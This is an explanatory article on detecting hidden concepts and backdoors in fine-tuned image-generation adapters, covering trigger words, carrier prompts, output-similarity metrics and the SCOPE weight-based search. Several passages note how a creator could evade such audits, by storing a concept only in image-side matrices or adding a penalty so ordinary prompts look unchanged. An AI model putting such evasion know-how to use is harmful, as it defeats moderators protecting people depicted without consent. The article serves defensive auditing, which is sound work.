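# Detecting concept-specific hidden behaviour in fine-tuned generative models

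## What a fine-tuned model can hide and what an auditor can inspect

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained generative model on a small set of chosen examples, so that it will draw a particular person, paint in a particular style or write in a particular manner. Whoever fine-tunes a model can publish it with their own description, which may be incomplete. Researchers who study hidden behaviour try to recover what the model learned without relying on that description. Much of their work compares the fine-tuned model with the base model, which is the model before fine-tuning. A prompt deserves a closer look when the fine-tuned model's outputs for it are very similar to each other and the base model would not have produced them.

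Suppose a platform for sharing image models receives a LoRA adapter, a small file that changes how an existing image generator behaves. The uploader's only description is "landscapes", and the sample pictures show lakes and mountains. A moderator loads the file, asks for a lake at dawn and gets one. But the file also makes the generator draw a real, recognisable woman when the prompt contains a particular word, which the moderator does not know and has no reason to guess.

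### How the models produce images and text

A diffusion model, the usual kind of image generator, learns to remove noise from pictures. During training, a program takes a clean picture x₀ and mixes it with random noise ε:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The number ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step t rises, so x_t starts out as almost the clean picture and ends as almost pure noise. The network receives x_t, the step number and a caption, and it has to predict ε. Training adjusts the network's weights to shrink the squared error of that prediction. To make a new picture, the generator starts from pure noise, predicts the noise in it, takes part of the prediction away and repeats this until a picture remains. (Most current systems do all of this on a compressed version of the picture and decode it at the end.)

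A text encoder turns the prompt into a series of vectors, one for each token (a word or a fragment of a word). Cross-attention layers inside the network then let each region of the emerging picture draw on those vectors. At every step, most generators also make a prediction for an empty prompt and push the result away from it by a factor called the guidance scale. Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Lurks Within?* that a higher guidance scale makes pictures match the prompt more closely but vary less. Because this setting alone can make a model's pictures suspiciously alike, an auditor who checks for such similarity has to run the fine-tuned model and the base model at the same scale.

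The two models should also start from the same noise. The noise comes from a random number generator, so a fixed seed reproduces it exactly. If both models receive the same prompt, settings and seed, any difference between their pictures comes from their weights.

A language model generates text one token at a time rather than by removing noise. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far, and a program draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Near zero, the program almost always picks the most likely token, so repeated runs give nearly the same answer whatever the model has learned. An auditor looking for unusual repetition therefore has to sample at a temperature high enough to allow variety.

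### What an adapter stores

Both kinds of model consist largely of weight matrices, tables of numbers that multiply the signal on its way through the network. Fine-tuning changes the numbers. Full fine-tuning may change all of them and yields a complete new model. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original matrix W and learns only a correction to it,

ΔW = BA,

where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A a short, wide one. A layer that used to compute Wz for an input z now computes Wz + BAz. The rank r, the number of columns in B and of rows in A, limits the size of the file. A matrix with 768 rows and 768 columns holds 589,824 numbers, whereas its correction at rank 32 needs only 49,152. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used open image model, Yuan and colleagues put a complete rank-32 adapter at about 25 MB, against about 5 GB for the full model.

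The algebra also helps to explain how an adapter can pass the moderator's lake test. Qiu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models*, break ΔW down into a few input directions v_j, each with a strength σ_j, and write the size of the correction for an input z as

‖ΔWz‖² = Σ σ_j² (v_jᵀz)².

If an input is orthogonal to all of those directions, the adapter adds no correction and the layer behaves as it did in the base model. If the word for the woman lies along a strong direction and the words for lakes and dawns are nearly orthogonal to it, ordinary prompts will barely activate what the adapter has learned about her. The separation is seldom this clean, because a real adapter modifies many layers and some of them receive image features instead of text. Still, nothing in the adapter format requires a learned concept to affect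 the output for unrelated prompts.

Teaching a model a specific concept doesn't take much material. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study of publicly downloadable models of identifiable people, found many whose creators reported using as few as 20 images.

### Three causes of the same surprise

The moderator can see that the landscape adapter produced a woman's face, but she does not yet know why. At least three explanations are possible, and they call for different responses.

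The simplest case is an undisclosed concept. The uploader trained the adapter on pictures of the woman, perhaps alongside some landscapes, and did not mention her. Qiu and colleagues define what they look for as the main training target that the creator intended and that training repeatedly reinforced, as distinct from other changes that occurred during training.

Hidden behaviour could also be an accidental side effect of modifying a model. In *DriftScope*, Laria, Han and colleagues (2026) measured such effects for several ways of modifying an image model, though not for LoRA. They had each model generate 240 pictures for every class in an image-recognition benchmark, averaged each class into a prototype, and tested how well the prototypes classified the benchmark's own test images. If a model gets worse at drawing horses, its prototypes should classify horses less accurately. After SPM,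 a method for removing unwanted concepts, was used to remove nudity, accuracy on the worst-hit class of the CIFAR-10 benchmark fell by up to 18.9 points, while FID, a standard measure of the overall difference between two sets of images, stayed low.

Their evidence is less clear for DreamBooth, which teaches a model a new subject from a handful of photographs and so is closer to the moderator's problem. On a benchmark of flower species, Stable Diffusion 1.5 lost an average of 2.88 points, with a standard deviation of 12.21. That spread is across models fine-tuned on ten different subjects, so it shows most directly that the side effects vary a great deal with the subject, although Laria and colleagues read it as severe damage to a few classes. Either way, a difference from the base model does not prove that somebody intended it.

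The remaining explanation is a backdoor, a deliberately planted behaviour that appears only when its trigger is present. The trigger is the word, phrase, character or topic that training tied to the behaviour. *TOKENSCANNER* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) describes a backdoored adapter as one that behaves normally in most cases, and may keep its advertised function, but produces content the attacker chose when the trigger is in the prompt.

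A trigger does not prove that an adapter has a backdoor, because ordinary adapters have trigger words too. Qiu and colleagues tested adapters that included a video-game character trained under "ChunLi" and a painting style trained under "watercolor painting". Users of such adapters normally want to be told the trigger word. A backdoor differs in its purpose and in how strictly its behaviour is limited to the trigger. Only the second difference can be observed in the model, and there are separate tests for it. The distinction is also not always clear. If the same hiker appears in half of somebody's landscape photographs, an adapter trained on them might learn her face without anyone having planned it, and the uploader would leave this out of his description without meaning to deceive anyone.

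An auditor can expose a hidden concept without finding the exact trigger. Any prompt that makes the fine-tuned model reveal the concept will do, and is called a carrier prompt. For the watercolour adapter, the search by Qiu and colleagues returned a jumbled prompt about snow and magical forests that contained the British spelling "watercolour". Nobody would have written it as a caption, but it brought out the style. Liu and Zhang similarly found that most fragments of a planted trigger, and most tokens close to it in the text encoder's representation, could also set off the behaviour. The moderator's task is therefore easier than guessing a password, because a prompt close to the trigger can be enough.

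### What the auditor can reach

The auditor's method depends on her access to the model. Through a hosted service, she can only send prompts and look at the outputs. This lets her test a prompt she already suspects by running it repeatedly and checking whether the outputs are unusually similar. Some detectors for image backdoors also rely on prompts and outputs, looking for abnormal consistency or for images that do not match their prompts. Liu and Zhang observe that these detectors judge one prompt at a time and may miss a backdoor when the trigger is absent. Outputs alone also don't show what the fine-tuning added. Many general image generators can draw a world-famous actress, so the auditor learns little about the adapter from a consistent likeness of one.

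An auditor who also has the base model can give both models the same prompts and matched seeds and compare their outputs. Laria and colleagues did this with 10,000 prompts and scored how much more or less common each of many visual concepts had become, on a scale where 0.5 means no change. When they ran a single model twice with different seeds as a control, the scores stayed close to 0.5. For most of the modified models, the scores of many concepts moved towards 0 or 1, so random sampling does not explain the shifts. The comparison still needs a prompt that brings out the hidden concept, and it does not reveal which changes the creator intended.

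An auditor who also has the weights can look for that prompt without generating anything. Liu and Zhang place every token of the text encoder's vocabulary into a few fixed sentences and calculate how strongly ΔW responds. Excluding model loading, the scan takes about 0.4 seconds for an adapter that modifies only the image network of a Stable Diffusion 1.5 model, and 3.4 seconds when it includes the text encoder. Rendering one picture for each of the roughly 49,000 tokens would take nearly three days, assuming five seconds per picture. A strong response only identifies a candidate, so the auditor still has to render pictures from it to see what it produces.

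A platform usually has the fullest form of access because the uploader gives it the file. Qiu and colleagues assume that a moderator has the adapter and a compatible base model, but no training data, trigger word or reference pictures of the person in question. They add that failing to find a carrier prompt is not evidence that the adapter is harmless.

All of this presupposes the correct base model. Suppose the fine-tuner started from weights W and the auditor compares the result with a different model, V. The difference between the two sets of weights is then

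ΔW + (W − V),

and the second term contains everything that separates the two base models, none of which the uploader of the adapter had any part in. Loading the adapter onto V does not repair the comparison either, because training shaped ΔW to work together with W, and on another model its effect may be weaker or distorted. A mistake between architectures tends to give itself away, since the matrices have different dimensions and the file will not load properly. Close relatives are the greater danger. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, gave the ten most popular complete models on the sharing platform CivitAI the one-word prompts "woman" and "man" under the same seed. Most of the ten descend from Stable Diffusion 1.5 or its larger successor SDXL, and their gender bias, above all the tendency to show women nude, was more pronounced than in the two originals.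 An auditor who took the original as the reference for an adapter made on one of these descendants could easily put that difference down to the adapter.

An auditor can usually obtain the right base model for an adapter because, as Yuan and colleagues note, an adapter cannot run without one. Recovering the correction ΔW is harder when a creator has merged it into the base weights W and published only the sum, because the auditor has to know which W to subtract.

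### What the labels cover

Reading a model's description takes far less work than any of this, and much of the current review relies on it. According to Yuan and colleagues, CivitAI relied mainly on information from uploaders to mark models as mature content or as depictions of real people, and uploaders applied those categories inconsistently. Platforms rely on uploaders partly because there are so many models. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the largest general repository, reports that it hosted more than 2 million public models in 2025. Liu and Zhang cite a June 2026 count by the company in which over 70% of 10,000 image-generation checkpoints were LoRA-based.

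Qiu and colleagues support their case for inspection by reporting that 15.27% of 221,304 assets on CivitAI were flagged for targeting real individuals. The figure comes from Wagner and Cetinic, who collected the platform's records up to January 2025. In their data, the 221,304 assets are all adapters, 33,804 of which had the platform's "person of interest" flag, and another 9,948 complete models are counted separately. Hawkins and colleagues got a similar count from creators' own tags, finding 34,439 CivitAI models tagged "Celebrity".

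The two counts agree closely enough to give a fair idea of how common openly labelled models of real people were. They don't cover the landscape adapter, which carries neither label. Any hidden cases would add to these counts, and neither study estimates how many there are.

The labels have probably become less informative since. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reported that CivitAI banned models of real people in May 2025, under pressure from payment processors and new legislation. Tagging a model with a celebrity's name used to gain the uploader an audience, but now it invites removal, so anyone who wants to keep such a model online has a reason to call it something else. Existing copies also stayed in circulation after the ban, and Wagner and Cetinic cite an investigation that traced about 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face.

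*Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine et al., 2026) presents the broadest study of the labels, covering the descriptions and embedded file data of 63,288 image adapters on one large platform. It concludes that metadata alone is an insufficient basis for moderation.

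## Measuring output diversity and overlap with the base model

Suppose the moderator has found a word that seems to make the landscape adapter generate a woman's face. She now wants to measure how similar the images for that prompt are to each other, and how much they differ from the base model's images for the same prompt.

### Three averages

She keeps the prompt fixed, picks R seeds and generates R images with the fine-tuned model and R with the base model, under the same settings. Then she runs every image through an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into a vector of several hundred numbers and gives similar vectors to pictures with similar content. Dividing each vector E(x) by its length,

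φ(x) = E(x) / ‖E(x)‖,

leaves only its direction. The dot product of two such unit vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

Let a_r be the unit vector of the fine-tuned model's image for seed r, and b_r that of the base model's image. (From here on, the letters A and B stand for the adapted model and the base model, and no longer for the two LoRA matrices.) Three averages summarise the batch:

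W_A = mean of a_r · a_s over all pairs of different seeds

W_B = mean of b_r · b_s over all pairs of different seeds

C = mean of a_r · b_s over all pairs of different seeds

W_A is the fine-tuned model's output coherence for this prompt, and 1 − W_A is its output diversity. C is the base-model overlap. With five seeds, W_A and W_B are each averages over 10 pairs. C is an average over 20 because a₁ · b₂ and a₂ · b₁ compare different pairs of images, so both are included.

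Researchers trying to make image generators' output more varied already use the within-model average. *Diverse Text-to-Image Generation via Contrastive Noise Optimization* (2025), for example, computes it over all images generated for one prompt and treats a lower value as greater diversity.

### Why each signal fails alone

A high W_A can come from the subject of the prompt rather than the adapter. Almost any image generator will draw much the same tower when a user asks for the Eiffel Tower, so W_A and W_B are both high for that prompt. Overlap with the base model, C, can be low simply because the adapter changes the output for every prompt. For example, an adapter that turns everything into watercolour moves all its images away from the base model's, including those of the lake at dawn. A low C then shows that the adapter does something, but doesn't single out the prompt that the moderator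 is worried about.

Coherence can also miss a planted behaviour. In *Cert-LAS*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) examined two watermarking methods, which plant a trigger in a model so that its owner can later prove where a copy came from. They measured the average squared pixel difference among images generated from the same prompt, then calculated the relative change in that average between prompts with and without the trigger. The change was 93.30% for WatermarkDM, whose trigger brings out one predefined image, and 2.45% for SleeperMark, whose trigger hides a string of bits in otherwise varied images. The two signals suit behaviours that give a prompt recurring visible content, such as a face or a character, rather than a hidden bit string.

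### Combining them into a distance

Let μ_A be the mean of all the unit vectors that the fine-tuned model could produce for the prompt, taken over every possible starting noise, and let μ_B be the same for the base model. The squared distance between the two means expands to

‖μ_A − μ_B‖² = μ_A · μ_A + μ_B · μ_B − 2 μ_A · μ_B.

If a and a′ come from independent draws of the fine-tuned model, the expected value of a · a′ is μ_A · μ_A, because the expectation of a product of independent quantities is the product of their expectations. W_A therefore estimates the first term. By the same argument W_B estimates the second and C the dot product in the third, which gives

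D = W_A + W_B − 2C.

This is a squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) with the dot product as the similarity measure. *Unbiased estimators for the variance of MMD estimators* (Sutherland, 2019) describes MMD in general as the distance between mean embeddings.

The four rows below use invented numbers, chosen to show how the formula behaves.

| Prompt (invented values) | W_A | W_B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
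| Carrier prompt for a hidden concept | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Famous landmark | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| Global style change | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| Broad prompt, left unchanged | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 |

The landmark prompt has the highest coherence of the four, and its D is close to zero because the base model draws the same thing. The broad prompt, perhaps "a photo of something interesting", has the lowest overlap, lower even than the carrier prompt's. But fine-tuning did not change its output, since its images differ from the base model's exactly as much as the base model's differ from one another. An auditor who ranked prompts by raw overlap would start with this unaffected prompt, so she has to compare C with each model's own diversity.

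Another way to do that is to divide C by √(W_A · W_B), which estimates the cosine of the angle between the two mean vectors. For the prompts in the table, this gives 0.62 for the carrier prompt, 0.98 for the landmark, 0.79 for the style change and 1 for the unchanged prompt. The order of the prompts now matches the changes made by fine-tuning.

D does not distinguish a gain in coherence from a loss. If the carrier prompt's coherences were swapped, with 0.88 for the base model and 0.60 for the fine-tuned model, D would still be 0.58, even though fine-tuning would have made the pictures more varied. The auditor therefore also needs the difference W_A − W_B. It is 0.28 for the carrier prompt and only 0.02 for the style change, which separates the two better than D alone. A style change can also raise coherence if the style is narrow.

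The within-model averages must leave out each image's similarity to itself. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014) gives both a biased estimate, which includes these self-pairs, and an unbiased one, which drops them. With five images per model, the bias is large. For the unchanged broad prompt, with separate seeds for the two models, including the self-pairs raises each within-model average from 0.35 to (5 + 20 × 0.35)/25 = 0.48. The formula then gives 0.26, the same value as for the style change.

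### What a difference of means leaves out

A behaviour that appears in only some of the pictures moves the mean only slightly. If a fraction f of the fine-tuned model's outputs show the hidden concept and the rest are unchanged, μ_A moves by f times as much as it would if every output showed the concept, and D is f² times as large. For example, if the same woman's face appears in one of every five pictures, D is 4% of what it would be if she appeared in all of them.

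Two sets of pictures can also have the same mean but be distributed differently around it. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) illustrates that a richer feature map lets MMD distinguish distributions by their variance as well as their mean. This is less of a problem for unit vectors, because their total spread around the mean is always 1 − ‖μ‖², so two sets with the same mean have the same total spread. But that spread can still be arranged differently, for instance as one loose cloud or two tight clusters.

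To detect differences that leave the mean unchanged, the auditor can replace the dot product with a similarity that falls off faster with distance. The rest of the calculation stays the same. The auditor adds the average similarity within each model's outputs and subtracts twice the average similarity between the two models' outputs. *AtteConDA* (2026) applies this general method to CLIP embeddings, which come from an encoder trained on captioned images, to compare original images with generated ones. The energy distance is a similar calculation that uses ordinary distances between points. *The Geometric Mechanics of Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) prefers it to the gap between two means because it is a broader measure of mismatch.

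The Vendi score, another option, uses the eigenvalues of the pairwise similarity matrix to calculate an effective number of distinct images. *Don't Settle at the Mode!* (2026) generates eight images per prompt, so its scores can range from 1 for identical images to 8 for completely distinct ones. If eight images form two groups of four, with identical images within each group and a similarity of 0 between groups, their mean pairwise similarity is 12/28, or 0.43, and their Vendi score is 2. If every pair instead has a similarity of 0.43, the mean is the same but the Vendi score is about 5.3. So if the woman appears in half of the pictures, the Vendi score may show a cluster that W_A does not.

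### Matched seeds

With matched seeds the auditor can also compare the two models picture by picture:

S = mean of a_r · b_r over the R seeds.

If the adapter has no effect on a prompt, both models generate the same image for each seed, so S is 1 however varied the prompt's images are. For the unchanged broad prompt, S would be 1 even though C was 0.35. S is therefore the quickest way to check whether anything changed.

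It is much less useful for finding out what changed. In *Assessing Open-world Forgetting in Generative Image Model Customization*, Laria, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2024), several of whom later worked on *DriftScope*, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on ten concepts, including a lamp, a dog and a lighthouse, with five photographs for each. They gave the base and fine-tuned models 10,000 user-written prompts, most of them unrelated to the ten concepts, and used CLIP to compare pictures generated from the same seed. If fine-tuning had altered nothing else, the similarities would have been concentrated at 1. With DreamBooth, almost all prompts drifted to some degree, and there was a long tail of very dissimilar pairs. In one pair, the content, colours and composition had all changed and the picture no longer matched its prompt. Fine-tuning on five photographs of a lamp can therefore produce a low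 S on a prompt about something else.

Laria and colleagues also found that this drift fell considerably when they added a training penalty that keeps the fine-tuned model's noise predictions close to the base model's on images from the new concept's general class. A creator who wanted an adapter to look innocent on ordinary prompts might use a similar penalty. It would probably make the lake at dawn more convincing, but it would also reduce the background drift that might otherwise hide the effect of a carrier prompt.

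C excludes the same-seed pairs used in S because the derivation of D assumed independent draws, and two images generated from the same noise are not independent. For the unchanged broad prompt with R = 5, averaging all 25 cross pairs would raise C to (5 × 1 + 20 × 0.35)/25 = 0.48. D would then be 0.70 − 0.96 = −0.26, which is impossible for a squared distance. Restricting C to pairs with different seeds, as in the definition above, avoids this. It also makes D exactly zero for an unchanged model, because a_r = b_r for every seed and C therefore equals both W_A and W_B. If each model used separate seeds, D would be zero only on average.

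### How SCOPE computes the two signals

Qiu and colleagues use both signals in SCOPE, their method for discovering what an adapter was trained to generate. Once SCOPE has searched the adapter's weights for a shortlist of promising prompts, it renders each of them in both models with five matched seeds. Its coherence score is the average pairwise cosine similarity, the same quantity as W_A and W_B:

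Coh(p) = 2 / (R(R − 1)) · Σ_{r<s} y_r(p) · y_s(p),

where y_r(p) is the unit vector of the image for prompt p and seed r. SCOPE keeps a prompt only if the fine-tuned model's coherence is at least as high as the base model's. Qiu and colleagues decided against a fixed threshold because some concepts naturally vary more than others. A prompt for a particular politician's portrait and a prompt for an oil-painting style would need quite different cut-offs, and the base model supplies one for each.

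The rule is lenient, since all four invented prompts above would pass it, including the landmark and the unchanged prompt, where the two coherences are equal. It removes prompts on which the adapter made the pictures less alike. If fine-tuning changed a prompt's pictures without really affecting their coherence, the prompt would still pass about half the time with five seeds.

The remaining prompts, M in number, then receive a distinctiveness score:

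Dist(p_i) = 1 − (1/M) Σ_j (1/R) Σ_r a_r(p_i) · b_r(p_j).

Qiu and colleagues' formal definition compares the two models' outputs for the same prompt, but this estimator compares the fine-tuned images for prompt p_i with the base model's images for all surviving prompts, one seed at a time. Every candidate is measured against the same set of base images, so a candidate gains no advantage just because the base model produces varied images for it.

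However, a prompt that the adapter doesn't affect can still score as distinctive if it is off-topic. Suppose a shortlist has nine prompts that produce portraits and one that produces bridges, and the adapter has no effect on the bridges. The bridge images match their own base images perfectly, but suppose their similarity to the base images for each portrait prompt is only 0.2. Distinctiveness is one minus the average similarity across all ten prompts, so the bridge prompt scores 1 − (1 + 9 × 0.2)/10 = 0.72. Qiu and colleagues note that visual outliers can look highly distinctive without representing the main concept, and SCOPE's final ranking also rewards agreement among the surviving prompts.

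When a moderator has only one suspicious prompt, M = 1 and the formula reduces to 1 − S, the same-seed comparison that drifts on nearly every prompt. In that case, D together with W_A − W_B is the better choice.

### Choosing an encoder

All of these numbers depend on which image features the encoder captures. SCOPE uses CLIP. *Charting the Parrot's Song* (2025), which measures how distinct collections of images are using MMD on unit-length vectors, also uses CLIP, because CLIP places images with similar styles, subjects and artistic concepts close together. That suits an auditor who is looking for a person or a style, regardless of where it appears in the frame.

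CLIP can give very similar embeddings to images that look plainly different to a person. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) searched two large image collections for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without any text. For example, a dog might face left in one picture and right in the other. The differences fell into nine groups, including orientation, number of objects, viewpoint and written text. In a follow-up test with 15 pairs per group, the CLIP model that SCOPE uses matched both pictures to their captions for only 19.3% of the pairs. It did best on colour and appearance (53.3%) and worst on written text (6.7%, or one pair). Larger models with more training data improved on only two of the nine groups.

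These percentages are not CLIP's general error rate, because the benchmark's pairs were selected adversarially against the original CLIP model, as *un²CLIP* (2025) points out. That paper also reports better scores after fine-tuning CLIP to capture more visual detail. The test also used captions, whereas the auditor compares images with images. But the pairs are still directly relevant to her, because they show that two pictures can have a CLIP similarity above 0.95 and still differ in something that matters. If an adapter's hidden content is a slogan on a T-shirt or a particular gesture, C could stay high and D could stay near zero.

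As a precaution, the auditor can repeat the calculation with a second encoder, which takes little extra work once the pictures exist. Work on image diversity often uses DINOv2. *Controllable Diverse Sampling through Pullback Directions* (2026) pairs it with SSCD, an encoder built to detect copied images. SSCD should respond strongly to an adapter that reproduces its training photographs and less to one that draws the same woman in new poses. If the suspected concept is a face, the auditor could also use a face-recognition network. She can compare how the encoders rank the prompts, but not the values themselves, since the same pair of pictures can score 0.95 in one encoder and 0.6 in another.

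An auditor could also ask a vision-language model, which takes in pictures and answers in words, how similar two images are. *PairBench* (2025) found that plain encoders can do at least as well at a much lower cost, and their scores don't depend on which image comes first. It also describes a way to make an encoder ignore a chosen property, by randomly altering that property in several copies of a picture and averaging the copies' vectors. The auditor could try this with colour if an adapter gives every picture the same tint.

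A harder problem is that overall similarity is vague, even to people. Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, showed experts two sets of images and asked which was more diverse. For sets of eight, the experts agreed with the intended answer 26.7% of the time when the question named no attribute and 53.3% when it named one, such as the material of a chair. Having them first count the different kinds in each set raised this to 77.9%. They also compared the Vendi score with human judgements of five image generators. With a well-chosen encoder, the score matched those judgements about 65% of the time, and 80% when the two generators being compared differed more.

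Suppose the hidden woman appears in a forest, then at a desk, then on a beach at night. Her face stays the same but almost everything else varies, so W_A may rise only a little. *T-DIG* (2026) uses a similarity measure that takes the name of a visual aspect, such as "pose" or "lighting", and compares the images on that aspect alone. This would help an auditor who suspects a recurring face. An auditor who has no idea what the adapter hides doesn't know which aspect to name, and would probably do best to find candidates with a general encoder and then check by eye what the images have in common.

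### How many images to generate

Published studies generate few images per prompt. SCOPE uses five images from each model to select prompts and generates ten per prompt in its final evaluation. Albuquerque and colleagues generated 20 per prompt and showed them to people in sets of eight.

Five images give 10 pairs and twenty give 190, but the pairs are not independent measurements, because each image appears in many of them. Suppose four of five images show the woman and have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, while the fifth came out badly and has a similarity of 0.3 to the rest. The bad image affects 4 of the 10 pairs and lowers W_A from 0.90 to 0.66. One such image among twenty would affect 19 of the 190 pairs and lower W_A only to 0.84.

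A standard error that treats the pairs as independent will usually be too small. The unbiased estimate of MMD is a U-statistic, a type of average whose theory accounts for the overlap between pairs. Sutherland derives unbiased formulas for the variance of the estimate and of the difference between two correlated estimates. The second formula is useful when the auditor compares two prompts that share base images. More simply, the auditor can resample whole seeds, keeping both models' pictures for each seed together, and recompute D each time. With only five seeds, the result will be rough.

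She also needs a reference value for D. The standard MMD test checks whether D differs from zero, which is not useful here because fine-tuning shifts nearly every prompt a little, and with enough images the test would flag them all. A more useful reference is the same adapter's D on a few dozen ordinary prompts. If most of them score around 0.26 because of a change in style, then 0.58 is remarkable and 0.30 is not. To control for sampling noise, she can compare two batches of base-model images made with different seeds, as Laria and colleagues did for their concept scores in *DriftScope*.

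Five images per model are enough to rank a long list of prompts roughly. However, the top prompt's score is probably exaggerated by chance, and the exaggeration grows with the number of prompts. Before relying on that score, the auditor should measure it again with new seeds and about twenty images from each model.

### Guidance and other settings

In symbols, with ε(p) and ε(∅) for the noise predictions with the prompt and with an empty one, and η for the guidance scale, each generation step uses

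ε̂ = ε(∅) + η · [ε(p) − ε(∅)].

The adapter can alter both predictions. Suppose that, for a given noisy picture, it adds δ to both, as a global style might, and a further δ_p only when the prompt contains the relevant word. The formula then gives the base model's guided prediction plus δ + η · δ_p. At η = 7.5, a common default for Stable Diffusion, guidance therefore makes the prompt-specific change that the auditor is looking for 7.5 times larger and leaves the common change as it is.

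Strong guidance also lowers diversity in both models. If it has already pushed W_B to 0.95, W_A can exceed W_B by at most 0.05, and a prompt that would have stood out at a weaker setting no longer does. It is sensible to measure both models at the settings recommended for the adapter, then repeat the measurement at a lower guidance scale. The image size, number of steps and sampling algorithm must also match between the models. Some samplers add fresh noise at every step, and the seed has to fix this noise too, or S will fall below 1 even for an unchanged model.

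## Searching for a prompt that exposes an unknown concept

Scoring a prompt by output coherence and base-model overlap requires a candidate prompt, and the moderator who has just received the landscape adapter doesn't have one.

### Searching by rendering

The obvious approach is to generate images for many prompts and keep the prompts that score well. Sharma and colleagues searched in roughly this way in a 2025 preprint, *Uncovering Activation Keys in the Dark*. According to Liu and Zhang, the method repeatedly samples from the diffusion model, which takes a lot of computation, to find the activation keys that an adapter has learned. They add that it focuses on discovering hidden concepts rather than detecting backdoors.

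With five seeds per model, scoring one prompt takes ten pictures, or 50 seconds at five seconds per picture. At that rate, scoring each of Stable Diffusion 1.5's roughly 49,000 tokens once would take about 28 days on a single graphics card. This would cover only single tokens, and many names consist of several.

An evolutionary search needs far fewer evaluations than trying every prompt, because it keeps recombining the best prompts it has found. The search in SCOPE, the discovery method by Qiu and colleagues, maintains 48 prompts for 100 generations and runs three times, which makes about 14,400 evaluations. If each evaluation required rendering, the search would need 144,000 images and take more than eight days, which is too long for any platform to spend on every upload.

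SCOPE narrows the search to a short list of candidate prompts before rendering any images. Qiu and colleagues observed that prompts are much more likely to produce coherent and distinctive images when they align well with the main input directions of the adapter's weight change. Computing this alignment takes only a pass through the text encoder.

### Scoring words against the weight change

The search uses the decomposition of the weight change ΔW into input directions v_j with strengths σ_j. If every training caption contains the same word, each training step adjusts the weights in response to nearly the same input vector, and the adjustments add up along that direction. Liu and Zhang derive this for a backdoor trigger, and Qiu and colleagues assume something similar for any concept the training pictures share. A detail that appears in only one picture should leave a much weaker trace.

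Two other studies make the assumption more plausible. Liu, Takikawa and Jacobson (2024), in *A LoRA is Worth a Thousand Pictures*, showed that adapter weights can describe an artistic style without generated pictures or knowledge of the training set. Bae, Jo and colleagues, in *Mechanistic Dissection of Cross-Attention Subspaces in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, found that cross-attention layers encode concepts in low-dimensional subspaces spanned by singular vectors, which are the same kind of directions as the v_j.

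This shortcut works for only part of an adapter. In a cross-attention layer, the key and value matrices take the prompt as input, whereas the query matrix takes the partly generated image. SCOPE therefore examines the text encoder and the key and value matrices, and ignores everything whose input depends on the image. A creator who stored a concept only in the ignored matrices could hide it from the search.

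At each matrix it examines, SCOPE keeps the two strongest directions. It scales a token's vector h to unit length and computes

g = (v₁ᵀh)² · (v₂ᵀh)².

Because the score is a product, a token has to align with both directions to score well. A token with projections of 0.5 and 0.5 scores 0.0625, while one with projections of 0.7 and 0.1 scores only 0.0049, even though the squared projections sum to 0.5 in both cases. The strengths σ_j determine which two directions SCOPE keeps, but they aren't used to calculate the score.

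Text encoders split unusual names into fragments, so a scan of single tokens can miss a name whose parts mean little separately. SCOPE joins up to three fragments into candidate words and discards any that score lower than their best fragment. It also considers 3,000 common short phrases from a public collection of prompts. The best words and phrases go into three pools, each with 30 words and 20 phrases. One pool is for the text encoder, and the other two are for the half of the image network that shrinks its representation of the picture and the half that then enlarges it.

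A full prompt takes three entries from each pool, which gives about 7.5 trillion possible prompts even if order is ignored. That is too many to score them all. SCOPE can't just combine the highest-scoring entries either, because the text encoder gives a word a different vector depending on the words around it. SCOPE therefore scores a complete prompt by recalculating each entry's alignment within it and taking the average.

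The evolutionary search looks for prompts with a high average. It chooses each parent by drawing three prompts at random and taking the best. It mixes the entries of two parents and occasionally swaps an entry for another from the same pool. Every three generations, it also takes up to four of the best prompts and tries every alternative in every position. One pass over four full prompts adds about 1,700 evaluations, so the three runs together could add more than 160,000. Rendering ten pictures for each evaluation would take over three months.

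A search like this tends to fill up with slight variations of a single prompt. To prevent that, SCOPE treats prompts that differ in three or fewer entries as one family, and only the best prompt in each family is eligible for selection. Each run then contributes its five best prompts and up to five others from different families. SCOPE also adds shortened versions of a few strong prompts, for a total of at most 48. Rendering these prompts produces up to 480 pictures, which would take 40 minutes at five seconds each. These times are estimates, because Qiu and colleagues report no running times and list measuring them as work to be done before deployment.

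### Choosing among the shortlisted prompts

SCOPE renders the shortlist in both models and removes the prompts on which the adapter lowered coherence. It ranks the M remaining prompts by

Con(p_i) + 0.5 · Dist(p_i),

where Dist is the distinctiveness score from the previous section and Con measures agreement across prompts:

Con(p_i) = 1/(M − 1) Σ_{j≠i} (1/R) Σ_r a_r(p_i) · a_r(p_j).

Con compares the fine-tuned model's pictures for one prompt with its pictures for every other remaining prompt, one seed at a time. These prompts were all shortlisted because they align with the adapter's main input directions. If differently worded prompts all produce the same face, the training probably repeated that face.

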